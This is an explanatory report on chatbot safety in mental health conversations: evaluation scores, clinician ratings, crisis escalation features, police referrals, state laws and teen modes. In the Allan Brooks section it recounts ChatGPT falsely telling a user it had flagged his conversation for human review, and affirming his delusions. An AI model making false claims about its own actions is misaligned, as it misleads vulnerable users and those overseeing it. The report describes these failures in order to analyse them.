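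In the published example on reliance, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them and cannot replace those people, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question gives the user a way to talk about what is going wrong in their relationships with other people, which a lecture about screen time would not.

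### Three measures of the October 2025 update

The retrained GPT-5 went into ChatGPT on 3 October 2025. OpenAI published three kinds of result later that month.

| Kind of conversation | Automated test: compliant replies, before and after | Live traffic: estimated fall in non-compliant replies | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
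| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated tests and the traffic estimates compared the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and the clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies in all.

In the automated test, failures on psychosis and similar conditions fell from 73% of replies to 8%, a relative cut of 89%. The cut was 61% for suicide and 94% for reliance. The automated test shows the largest improvement in two of the three areas, and the clinicians saw the smallest in all three.

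Part of the explanation is the choice of test conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. An old model will score badly on tests built from its own weak points, and almost any change will improve the score. The mental health and reliance tests were also new, so OpenAI could not run them before launching the August model. It already had tests for self-harm, and the August model had less room to improve on those. OpenAI adds in its documentation for GPT-5.1, a later model, that its offline tests are typically very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models, and are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

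The traffic estimates concern real users, but the relevant conversations are rare and OpenAI has to find them first. The 65% figure for suicide reflects both the retraining and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced in the same period.

The clinicians' lower figures are more puzzling because they used a different baseline. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that the original GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further cut of 65% would bring the total reduction from GPT-4o to about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. They rated hard cases, which may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained the model to follow its own written guides and had the automated graders apply those guides, whereas clinicians use their own judgment.

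The automated tests are also easier to pass than "compliant with desired behaviour" suggests. The addendum gives almost the same scores as the main announcement for mental health and reliance, but defines them as the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A reply can meet that standard and still be clumsy or cold. For self-harm, the addendum reports two tests. Scores rose from 87% to 93% on expressions of intent and from 81% to 89% on requests for instructions. Both starting scores are above 77%, so the 77% in the main announcement can't be an average of them and must come from a different set of conversations or a different way of counting.

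The clinicians' ratings therefore deserve the most weight, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and published only the relative change. If they had disliked half of GPT-4o's replies, a 39% cut would still leave about three in ten. All of these measures are ratings of text, and none includes a follow-up with users to see whether the reply helped.

The retraining does not seem to have weakened the model's other abilities much. Its accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

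### When the clinicians disagree

Clinicians who judged the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially if the clinicians approved of most replies. If they judged half the replies desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54, similar to that of the raters in the study by Morrin and colleagues. If they judged 80% desirable, it would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

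Some of the disagreement may be ordinary error. Suppose every reply has a correct verdict and each clinician reaches it 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians would then agree on about 74% of replies, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. Such errors could also make the clinicians' figures understate an improvement. If 50% of the old model's replies and 20% of the new model's were truly bad, the real reduction would be 60%, but these clinicians would mark 50% and 29% as bad and report a reduction of 42%. The automated figures probably overstate the improvement.

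The rest of the disagreement is likely to be about what good care looks like, and more careful rating won't remove it. Clinicians can reasonably differ over how soon to contradict a delusion, or how hard to press someone to call a doctor. If the ideal answers in the training data come from people who disagree on these questions, the model may learn to challenge a belief in one conversation and avoid the same belief in the next. A written guide prevents this by picking one approach. An automated grader that applies the guide will then give the model high marks, but many clinicians may still think the approach is wrong.

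Developers can use the amount of disagreement among experienced people to decide how strict training should be. Few clinicians would want a chatbot to confirm a user's belief that planes are inserting thoughts into their head, so training can be strict about that. Where experienced people disagree, accepting several kinds of answer makes more sense than marking one of them as a failure. Asking people other than clinicians would also help. Anthropic has begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is consulting clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts.

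### Anthropic's single-message tests

Anthropic trains Claude for these conversations with reinforcement learning. The company bases its standard for an appropriate answer partly on human feedback and partly on data it has generated to reflect Claude's intended character, with advice from its own specialists.

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a single message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic wrote some messages that pose a clear risk, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis, and others that are benign, such as a question about suicide prevention research. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to the risky messages 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time, and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. None of the four refused more than 0.075% of the benign requests.

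The two scores need to be read together, because a model could get a perfect score on the risky messages by refusing everything, or on the benign ones by answering everything. High scores on both are good evidence that a model can be safe without shutting people out.

But the test is easy in other ways. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous messages, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, but the published percentages cover only clear risk and benign requests. Mpathic's role-plays suggest that models struggle with the unclear cases. Scores also fall in long conversations, and Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) argue in *MHSafeEval* that tests of single replies miss harm that builds up gradually.

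Anthropic ran these tests without a system prompt, to see what the model does by itself. On Claude.ai, the system prompt adds guidance. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort, because clinicians dispute their value and research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. If a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder, Claude should avoid giving precise diet and nutrition figures. Anthropic also tells Claude to refer users to a current eating disorder helpline instead of one that has closed, whose number a model can easily have learned from old web pages.

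### Scores in 2026

Claude scores close to the maximum on single-message tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages and found that 99.3% of its replies to risky messages about suicide and self-harm were harmless without a system prompt, and 100% with the Claude.ai prompt. The prompt also made the model slightly more likely to refuse benign requests, raising the rate from 0% to 0.45%. On disordered eating, 95.7% of replies were harmless without the prompt and 99.4% with it, and the model refused no benign requests in either case.

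Such scores no longer distinguish between good models. Fable 5.1, its predecessor Fable 5 and Opus 5 all score within a tenth of a percentage point of each other on the suicide test without a prompt, well inside the margin of error. Anthropic's policy experts learned more by reading the conversations. They found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5, the previous model in its class, to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish them from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It also avoided promising that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services.

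They also found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which tends to validate it as a way of coping, and sometimes endorsed a user's fears about seeking help. These statements appeared in replies that discouraged self-harm and recommended human support, so a grader looking for harmful replies could easily miss them. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does, but this only partly fixed the problem.

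Anthropic had also used the system prompt in June to address most of the decline it found in how Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm. This method is fast, but Claude.ai's system prompt does not carry over to products that other companies build on the same models through a programming interface. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 94% of longer conversations with the prompt and 60% without it. Anthropic urges those companies to add comparable safeguards, so their users' safety depends partly on whoever writes the prompt.

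OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives the following scores for a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the one it replaced. OpenAI chose difficult cases and ran the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product. In the simulated conversations, another model plays a user who pushes for bad answers. The score for these is the share of replies that break no policy.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
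|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, cases based on real traffic | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Under-18s: self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change, so these numbers can't reliably be compared with those of October 2025 to show a trend. Results within the table can be compared, and not all of them improved. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that this worsening was statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users. That may be right,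 but OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that only about one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thinking, so a trial would need a lot of traffic to detect a change in how the model answers such messages.

The eating disorder score for under-18s rose by 17 points, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on the under-18 tests, which suggests that the eating disorder test contains few cases. Even at the higher score, about one in five replies to hard cases broke the rules for teenagers.

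OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test. It did better on all six tests for under-18s, with one of the largest gains on eating disorders. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into the model's main post-training. It also tested conversations about self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the danger, and found significant gains.

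The main score in that card is now the "safe completion rate", which checks only that the model's response and actions are not disallowed, not that they help the user. OpenAI therefore measures needless refusals separately. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. Either a refusal or a judgmental caveat can end the conversation for someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts.

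Newer models do not always score higher. After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the blogger thezvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some of its scores on general safeguard measures had fallen. He was not worried, because most of the rates remained very high and he suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. He may be right, but a developer's own scores cannot show whether the rules are wrong, since the developer also wrote them. Leibowicz and Saltz want technical and clinical experts from outside the companies to run their own evaluations, and mental health researchers to have access to the real systems.

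## The case for detecting danger and bringing in other people

A chatbot can't drive to someone's flat, sit with them overnight or get them an earlier doctor's appointment, however well it replies. Supporters of detection argue that when a developer's systems detect signs of serious danger, someone who can do those things sometimes needs to know. The drawback is that software, and sometimes staff, must monitor conversations that users think of as private.

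### Sophie Rottenberg and Allan Brooks

Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT for months as a therapist named Harry. It sometimes suggested that she seek help, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports, but it alerted nobody, even when she asked it to help with a suicide note. Her best friend came across the conversations on her laptop about six months after her death, according to RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. Rottenberg was also seeing a therapist in person, who might have acted on what she had typed if anyone had passed it on.

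Her mother, Laura Reiley, distinguishes suicidal thoughts from a stated plan. She told RTÉ that if a user names a day, a mechanism should alert the authorities. Most people would expect a friend who heard the same thing to act. The difficulty is the number of alerts this could produce. By OpenAI's 2025 estimate, about 1.5 million of every billion weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. If only one in a hundred of them named a day, the authorities would receive 15,000 alerts a week, some of them false. Developers have mostly built weaker measures instead.

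Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with the help of a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

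Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read Brooks's whole transcript with his permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation, and a few hours later said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither trigger a review nor see whether automatic flags existed. A false promise like this can be worse than no promise, because a user who thinks that staff are already reading may stop looking for help. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly.

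Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, he received general advice about chatbots' mistakes. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and got no better result.

Adler then ran the transcript through a set of classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT researchers and released publicly. They marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler got these results months after the event, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI saw a live alert and ignored it. He complains that the company had tools that could spot the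 problem but had not set them up to trigger a response. The percentages would be more informative if compared with the rates in ordinary conversations, because a classifier that marks most friendly replies would mark most of these too.

OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product handles distress. This response addresses ChatGPT's replies more than the support team's failure to escalate a user's direct request.

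### Helpline banners and safer models

A developer that detects danger can respond in several ways, listed here from the least intrusive to the most.

| Measure | Who else learns of it | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Nobody | Whether to contact the helpline |
| Switch to a safer model | Nobody | Whether to go on talking |
| Human review | The developer's staff | Very little once software flags the conversation |
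| Notice to a chosen contact | Staff, and one person who learns only the general reason | Whether to name someone, whom to name, and when to remove them |
| Notice to a parent | Staff, and a parent who receives limited information | Little, since the parent manages the settings |
| Report to the police | Staff and the police | Nothing |

ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts for Anthropic's helpline banner on Claude.ai, so a user in Britain sees a British helpline. The banner also appears for fiction centred on suicide and for people asking how to help someone else. Such a broad trigger is reasonable because an unneeded banner only irritates a novelist briefly and doesn't alert anyone else. Claude keeps replying, so a person in distress isn't left with only a phone number. The drawback is a loss of privacy, because software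 scans everyone's conversations for signs of crisis, including those of people who would never have agreed to it.

A banner with a crisis line's number leaves it to the user to call. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of them went through repeated crises while chatting. The researchers took this to mean that phone numbers may not be enough, and suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join them.

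Their data don't show that helpline numbers fail, because these users often didn't get one. In the 69 cases where a user's message expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only 56% of the time. People helped early on by a helpline would also be less likely to end up in the sample. The suggestion is still interesting, because a responder who joins the chat saves the user from having to call. But this would also put a stranger into a conversation the user had thought was private, and someone would have to pay for the responders.

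Rerouting, which OpenAI has used in ChatGPT, sends the conversation to a model that is better at handling sensitive subjects. No person reads the conversation, so rerouting affects privacy about as much as a banner does, but it may damage trust more. A user attached to one model could find that it suddenly sounds different just when they most want to talk to it, and leaving the switch unexplained would make this worse.

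The new model also has to continue from whatever the old one said. Anthropic tested something similar by prefilling models with real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Rerouting can therefore help when a conversation has gone wrong, but a developer has to test how well the receiving model recovers, because scores on fresh conversations don't measure that.

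Rerouting would suit a case like Brooks's. He had to doubt ChatGPT before he asked Gemini, and rerouting would have given him a second opinion even if he had no doubts. The classifiers that Adler used also rate the chatbot's messages, so a developer could switch models when the chatbot agrees with everything, without deciding whether the user is ill.

### Human review

A classifier can detect an alarming phrase without capturing what the user meant by it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained staff therefore assess accounts flagged for possible violence. They read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, under confidentiality rules and with limited access to user information.

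Human review is a large step for the user, because a stranger may read something they have told nobody else. But it also protects them from the worse intrusion of a false alarm to their family, since a reviewer who recognises a song lyric or a bitter joke can dismiss the flag. A developer that skipped human review to protect users' privacy would have to send families either more false alarms or almost no alerts.

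Under Trusted Contact, OpenAI's system for adults at risk of suicide, ChatGPT must warn the user before staff review the conversation. OpenAI makes no similar promise about reviews for violence, presumably because a warning could help someone who is planning an attack.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. Its announcement and help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the following steps.

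1. Opt-in. An adult with a personal ChatGPT account names one other adult in the settings. Business and university workspaces don't offer the feature.
2. Acceptance. The other person receives an invitation with the user's name and email address and an explanation of the role. They have one week to accept. If they decline or don't respond, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated flag. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
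4. Warning. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start that conversation.
5. Human review. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
6. Notice. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to guidance on how to do so. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

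Users can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI does not explain whether removing the contact after the warning also stops the notice. Warning users is honest, and it may lead them to call the contact themselves, which would often be better than a message from a company. But it also gives time to users who want to keep the matter hidden.

Leaving out the transcript keeps a friend from reading months of the user's private thoughts, but the friend then can't tell a passing remark from a plan for that evening. A careful friend would have to treat every notice as urgent, which could be hard to keep up after a few false alarms. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe and that they should call the emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

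Trusted Contact might not have helped either Rottenberg or Brooks. Rottenberg would have had to name someone in advance, while hiding how she felt from the people closest to her. Before the launch, Futurism pointed out that some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want another person to know. Brooks's grandiose beliefs would not have met the criteria, because the trigger is suicide. In May OpenAI used the broader term "self-harm", so the trigger may have narrowed since.

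The feature suits people who know that an illness may return and who name a contact, such as a sister, while they are well. Futurism expected it to be most useful to people like this, but noted that they would have to know that heavy chatbot use could be risky for them, and that OpenAI did not warn new users of this. A version that also covered mania and delusions would be more useful for people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Its notice would need to be more cautious, since a relative who learns that someone "may be delusional" could treat everything that person says as a symptom.

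### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They cannot read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them by email, text message or push notification if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert includes only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe. Acute distress is a broader trigger than talk of suicide, which is the trigger for Trusted Contact.

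OpenAI has since extended the alerts to rule violations involving violent acts or threats, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı*. OpenAI developed the extension with Moonshot, an organisation that monitors and tries to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, argues that an alert lets a family act and find support early.

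Teenagers under parental controls, unlike adults, cannot choose who will be alerted in a crisis. A parent is the right person for most teenagers, but if a fifteen-year-old writes that he can't go on because his father hits him, alerting the father could put him in more danger. The alert's limited wording would not protect him if his father questioned him about it. He could not use Trusted Contact instead, because OpenAI restricts it to adults. Developers could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and have reviewers decide which of the two to alert. These alerts help only if they arrive, and Common Sense Media's testing of ChatGPT for Teens casts doubt on whether they do.

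### Reports to the police

Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to the police but did not report suicidal users, to protect their privacy. OpenAI's April 2026 account of police referrals also covers only harm to others. OpenAI therefore describes no way for anyone outside the company to learn that a suicidal adult who has named no contact is in danger, a gap that Reiley wants closed.

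There are good reasons to be cautious about involving the police. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe in April 2025 that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned violence. The same day, after an altercation, his father called the police, hoping they would take his son for a psychiatric evaluation. Nolan reports that Taylor charged at the officers with a knife and that they shot him dead. Taylor's father made that call, but an automated report from a chatbot company could bring the same kind of response to someone in the same state, and the officers might know even less about the person.

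Failing to alert the police can also cost lives. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of the person who would kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. After staff reviewed the account, the company banned it but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would report the same account under its revised criteria, which allow a referral even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. OpenAI found a second account after the killer's name became public, so the ban had not reliably kept the person off ChatGPT.

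OpenAI's staff had disagreed about such cases. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which investigators pushed for more than the 15 to 30 referrals the company typically made each year. The legal team favoured more privacy, and the company pointed to the distress police cause by arriving unannounced at a young person's home. Staff also discussed a Texas teenager who had role-played a shooting at his own school for hours. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. One decision not to report was followed by disaster and the other by no known harm, but staff had to make both based on disturbing text.

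OpenAI has since become much more willing to report users. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though it gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That would be more than 25 times the earlier annual rate, based on the *Journal*'s figures, if both counts cover the same kind of referral. The total does not show how many of these users were dangerous, or how many were ill.

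Anthropic also reports some users to law enforcement. In September 2026 a Florida woman wrote in what she called her Claude "diary" that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. In another case, described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026), South Korean police searched a man's home on 2 December after he had threatened in a chat to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. They found no explosives and judged there was no danger, but were still considering charges. The man said he had been angry at Claude's answers and was swearing at it as a joke.

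A company that learns a user has made a specific threat and recently acquired a gun can hardly justify telling no one. But people who use a chatbot as a diary will reasonably conclude that it isn't private, and some may stop writing down the thoughts they most need to discuss. A developer can limit this damage by stating plainly, before anyone is in crisis, what its staff may read and whom they may tell.

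### What US state laws require

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, broadly defined as systems that hold ongoing, human-like conversations with a user. All twelve require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Three of the laws are in force.

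| State | In force | What the crisis protocol must include |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Since 5 November 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm; referral |
| California | Yes | Measures against suicide and self-harm content; referral; publication of the protocol |
| Hawaii | Yes | Detection and referral; evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Washington | From 1 January 2027 | Detection and referral; measures against content that encourages self-harm; publication |
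| Oregon | From 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus further intervention if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts |
| Colorado and Georgia | During 2027 | Detection and referral; escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Idaho and Nebraska | From 1 July 2027 | Detection and referral |
| Connecticut, Iowa and Rhode Island | During 2027 | Detection and referral |

The New York statute, in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without such a protocol. California's more detailed law, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they have issued. It also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Washington and Oregon also require yearly counts of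 referrals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). A company can raise its count just by showing more banners, so regulators will learn little from it about whether anyone got help.

Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii as the only state besides Oregon whose law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. But California's statute has the same requirement. Oregon's law goes further by requiring providers to use clinical best practice to decide what the AI does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number.

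These laws mostly require only the least intrusive measure. A classifier and a banner can do most of the detecting and referring, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Washington's law expressly allows automated responses. Tobey and colleagues list no duty to tell a relative or the police, even in the three states that require escalation.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, proposes a duty to report clear threats to the police, with an independent body of experts to review difficult cases. It concedes that a reporting duty alone might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was not necessarily clear that there was a credible and imminent threat. The expert body is the more useful part, because it would take borderline decisions away from companies, which have to consider lawsuits and their users' goodwill. For suicidal users, the experts would also need the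 option of sending a crisis team instead of the police.

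## The case for limiting access, time and human-like behaviour

Better training and better detection both depend on a model or classifier getting hard cases right. Supporters of restrictions think this happens too rarely for some people and uses, and that developers should therefore not offer those uses to those people. A crude restriction can still work because it relies on something simpler than a diagnosis, such as a user's age or the time of night, but it will also affect many people who were in no danger.

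Most restrictions now in use apply to minors. A developer can estimate age more easily than it can recognise a delusion, and few people object in principle to treating a thirteen-year-old differently from an adult.

### Common Sense Media's advice to teenagers

Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support, and explains why in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Its researchers, with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions that commonly affect teenagers. They used both single messages and long conversations in which the symptoms came out gradually.

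The chatbots often handled short, clear statements well. In longer conversations, they missed signs spread over several messages, or gave physical or lifestyle explanations for symptoms a psychiatrist would have treated as an emergency. Companies had improved the chatbots' responses to explicit talk of suicide, but about one in five young people have a diagnosed mental health condition, and most of what they might tell a chatbot is less explicit.

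Some of the objections would remain even if models got better at spotting symptoms. A teenager who has seen a chatbot get her algebra right may trust it just as much about her panic attacks. Chatbots also tend to end their replies with a question or an offer, which invites another message. Common Sense Media thinks they should instead aim to quickly refer the teenager to a parent, counsellor or doctor.

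The testers judged replies and did not follow any teenagers over time. Their results show that chatbots fell short of what psychiatrists would want, but not that confiding in one leaves teenagers worse off than telling nobody. Developers have since replaced the tested models. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers five therapy apps and rates a popular one an unacceptable risk, but also says that a safer design exists.

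### Why good crisis features did not change the verdict on Claude

Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) is a useful test of the organisation's argument because the testers found so much to like. They opened accounts with false ages and posed as users aged 13 to 17. When they showed signs of a crisis, Claude offered a way to call or text 988, the American crisis line, from inside the app, and it held its position when they pushed back. When one tester called Claude a close friend, it explained why it could not be one and asked whether anyone in the tester's life could. The review rated the overall risk as moderate but still concluded that Claude was "not safe or reliable" for teenagers' emotional support.

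One reason was that much of this caution disappeared when a tester opened a new chat. Claude refused to discuss harmful substances with testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking, but answered the same question in detail in a new chat. It also sometimes warned against something and then helped with it anyway. When asked how to hide scars, it gave advice before asking whether they came from self-harm.

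Better memory and further training might fix those faults, but Common Sense Media's other reason is harder to address. Good advice about a personal struggle depends on knowing the person, as a friend or family doctor does, and Claude has only what the user types. The testers found its replies overconfident in some conversations and too generic in others.

They also complained that Claude asked follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges, which prolongs conversations that ought to end with a person taking over. Seven months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, made nearly the opposite complaint about ChatGPT. Its October 2026 report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, found that virtually all of ChatGPT's replies to serious crisis prompts contained a question before the teen mode launched, and only 13% did afterwards. Both complaints can be right, because "Are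 you safe right now?" helps establish how urgent the situation is, while "Do you want to tell me more?" mostly keeps the teenager typing. But a developer that trains a model to ask fewer questions may lose the useful ones, and ChatGPT still ended its crisis replies with offers to keep chatting.

Common Sense Media's advice is hard to build into a product. A model that refused to discuss emotional subjects with teenagers would turn away a fifteen-year-old who mentions suicidal thoughts while asking for help with an essay. Developers therefore mostly restrict who can use the product, when and for how long, and how much it behaves like a companion.

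### Age minimums and age prediction

Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, and OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13. Both companies start from the age users give at sign-up. Self-declaration costs the companies little and requires no documents, but a child can get past it by entering a false birth year. OpenAI also requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but does not check for it at sign-up.

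A high minimum age excludes teenagers who are honest about their age, such as a seventeen-year-old who wants Claude's help with chemistry homework. Teenagers who lie can still use it, though Anthropic built it for adults. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude often asked for the user's age before sensitive conversations and became more careful if the tester dodged the question. But it kept talking even when there was substantial evidence that the user was a teenager.

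As a second check, OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the model's inputs as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. The estimate can override a stated date of birth and can change later. If it suggests the user is a minor, ChatGPT switches the account to teen mode and invites the user to verify their age. OpenAI also defaults to teen mode when it isn't confident either way.

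That default protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. If 900 million of a billion users were adults and the system misjudged 2% of them, it would put 18 million adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have already complained of being put there. A nurse who works nights and asks for help with her daughter's algebra might look like a teenager by these signals.

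An adult whom OpenAI has placed in teen mode can leave it by verifying her age with Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the document. An adult who would rather not verify her age can usually stay in teen mode, but OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that in some places the law requires verification before a user can continue. These demands may be hardest on some vulnerable adults, such as those who believe that someone is watching them and are unlikely to react well to a request to film their face.

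Adults face these drawbacks whether or not the system identifies teenagers, and the institute's tests with accounts registered to adults give reason to doubt that it does.

### What ChatGPT for Teens switches on

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a mode for users aged 13 to 17. The mode is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. A content filter that teenagers cannot turn off reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. The mode also adds break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, a warning before some image uploads, and prompts that steer homework requests towards Study Mode, which gives hints instead of answers.

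A parent who links their account to a teenager's can change more settings. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* lists these settings and their defaults, and the most relevant are below.

| Setting | Default | What the parent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Whether the stronger content filter applies |
| Reference saved memories | Varies by region | Whether ChatGPT draws on past conversations to personalise replies |
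| Voice Mode | On | Whether the teenager can talk to ChatGPT aloud |
| Improve the model for everyone | On | Whether OpenAI can train models on the teenager's conversations |
| Study Mode and Study Hours | Off | Whether, or when, new chats start in Study Mode |
| Quiet Hours | Off | When the teenager cannot use ChatGPT |

The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, and it ends automatically when OpenAI determines that the user is an adult. The defaults probably matter more than the controls, since many families will never open the menu. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points to social media, where such controls have done little for most households because parents find them confusing or never use them. It supports separate products for minors in principle.

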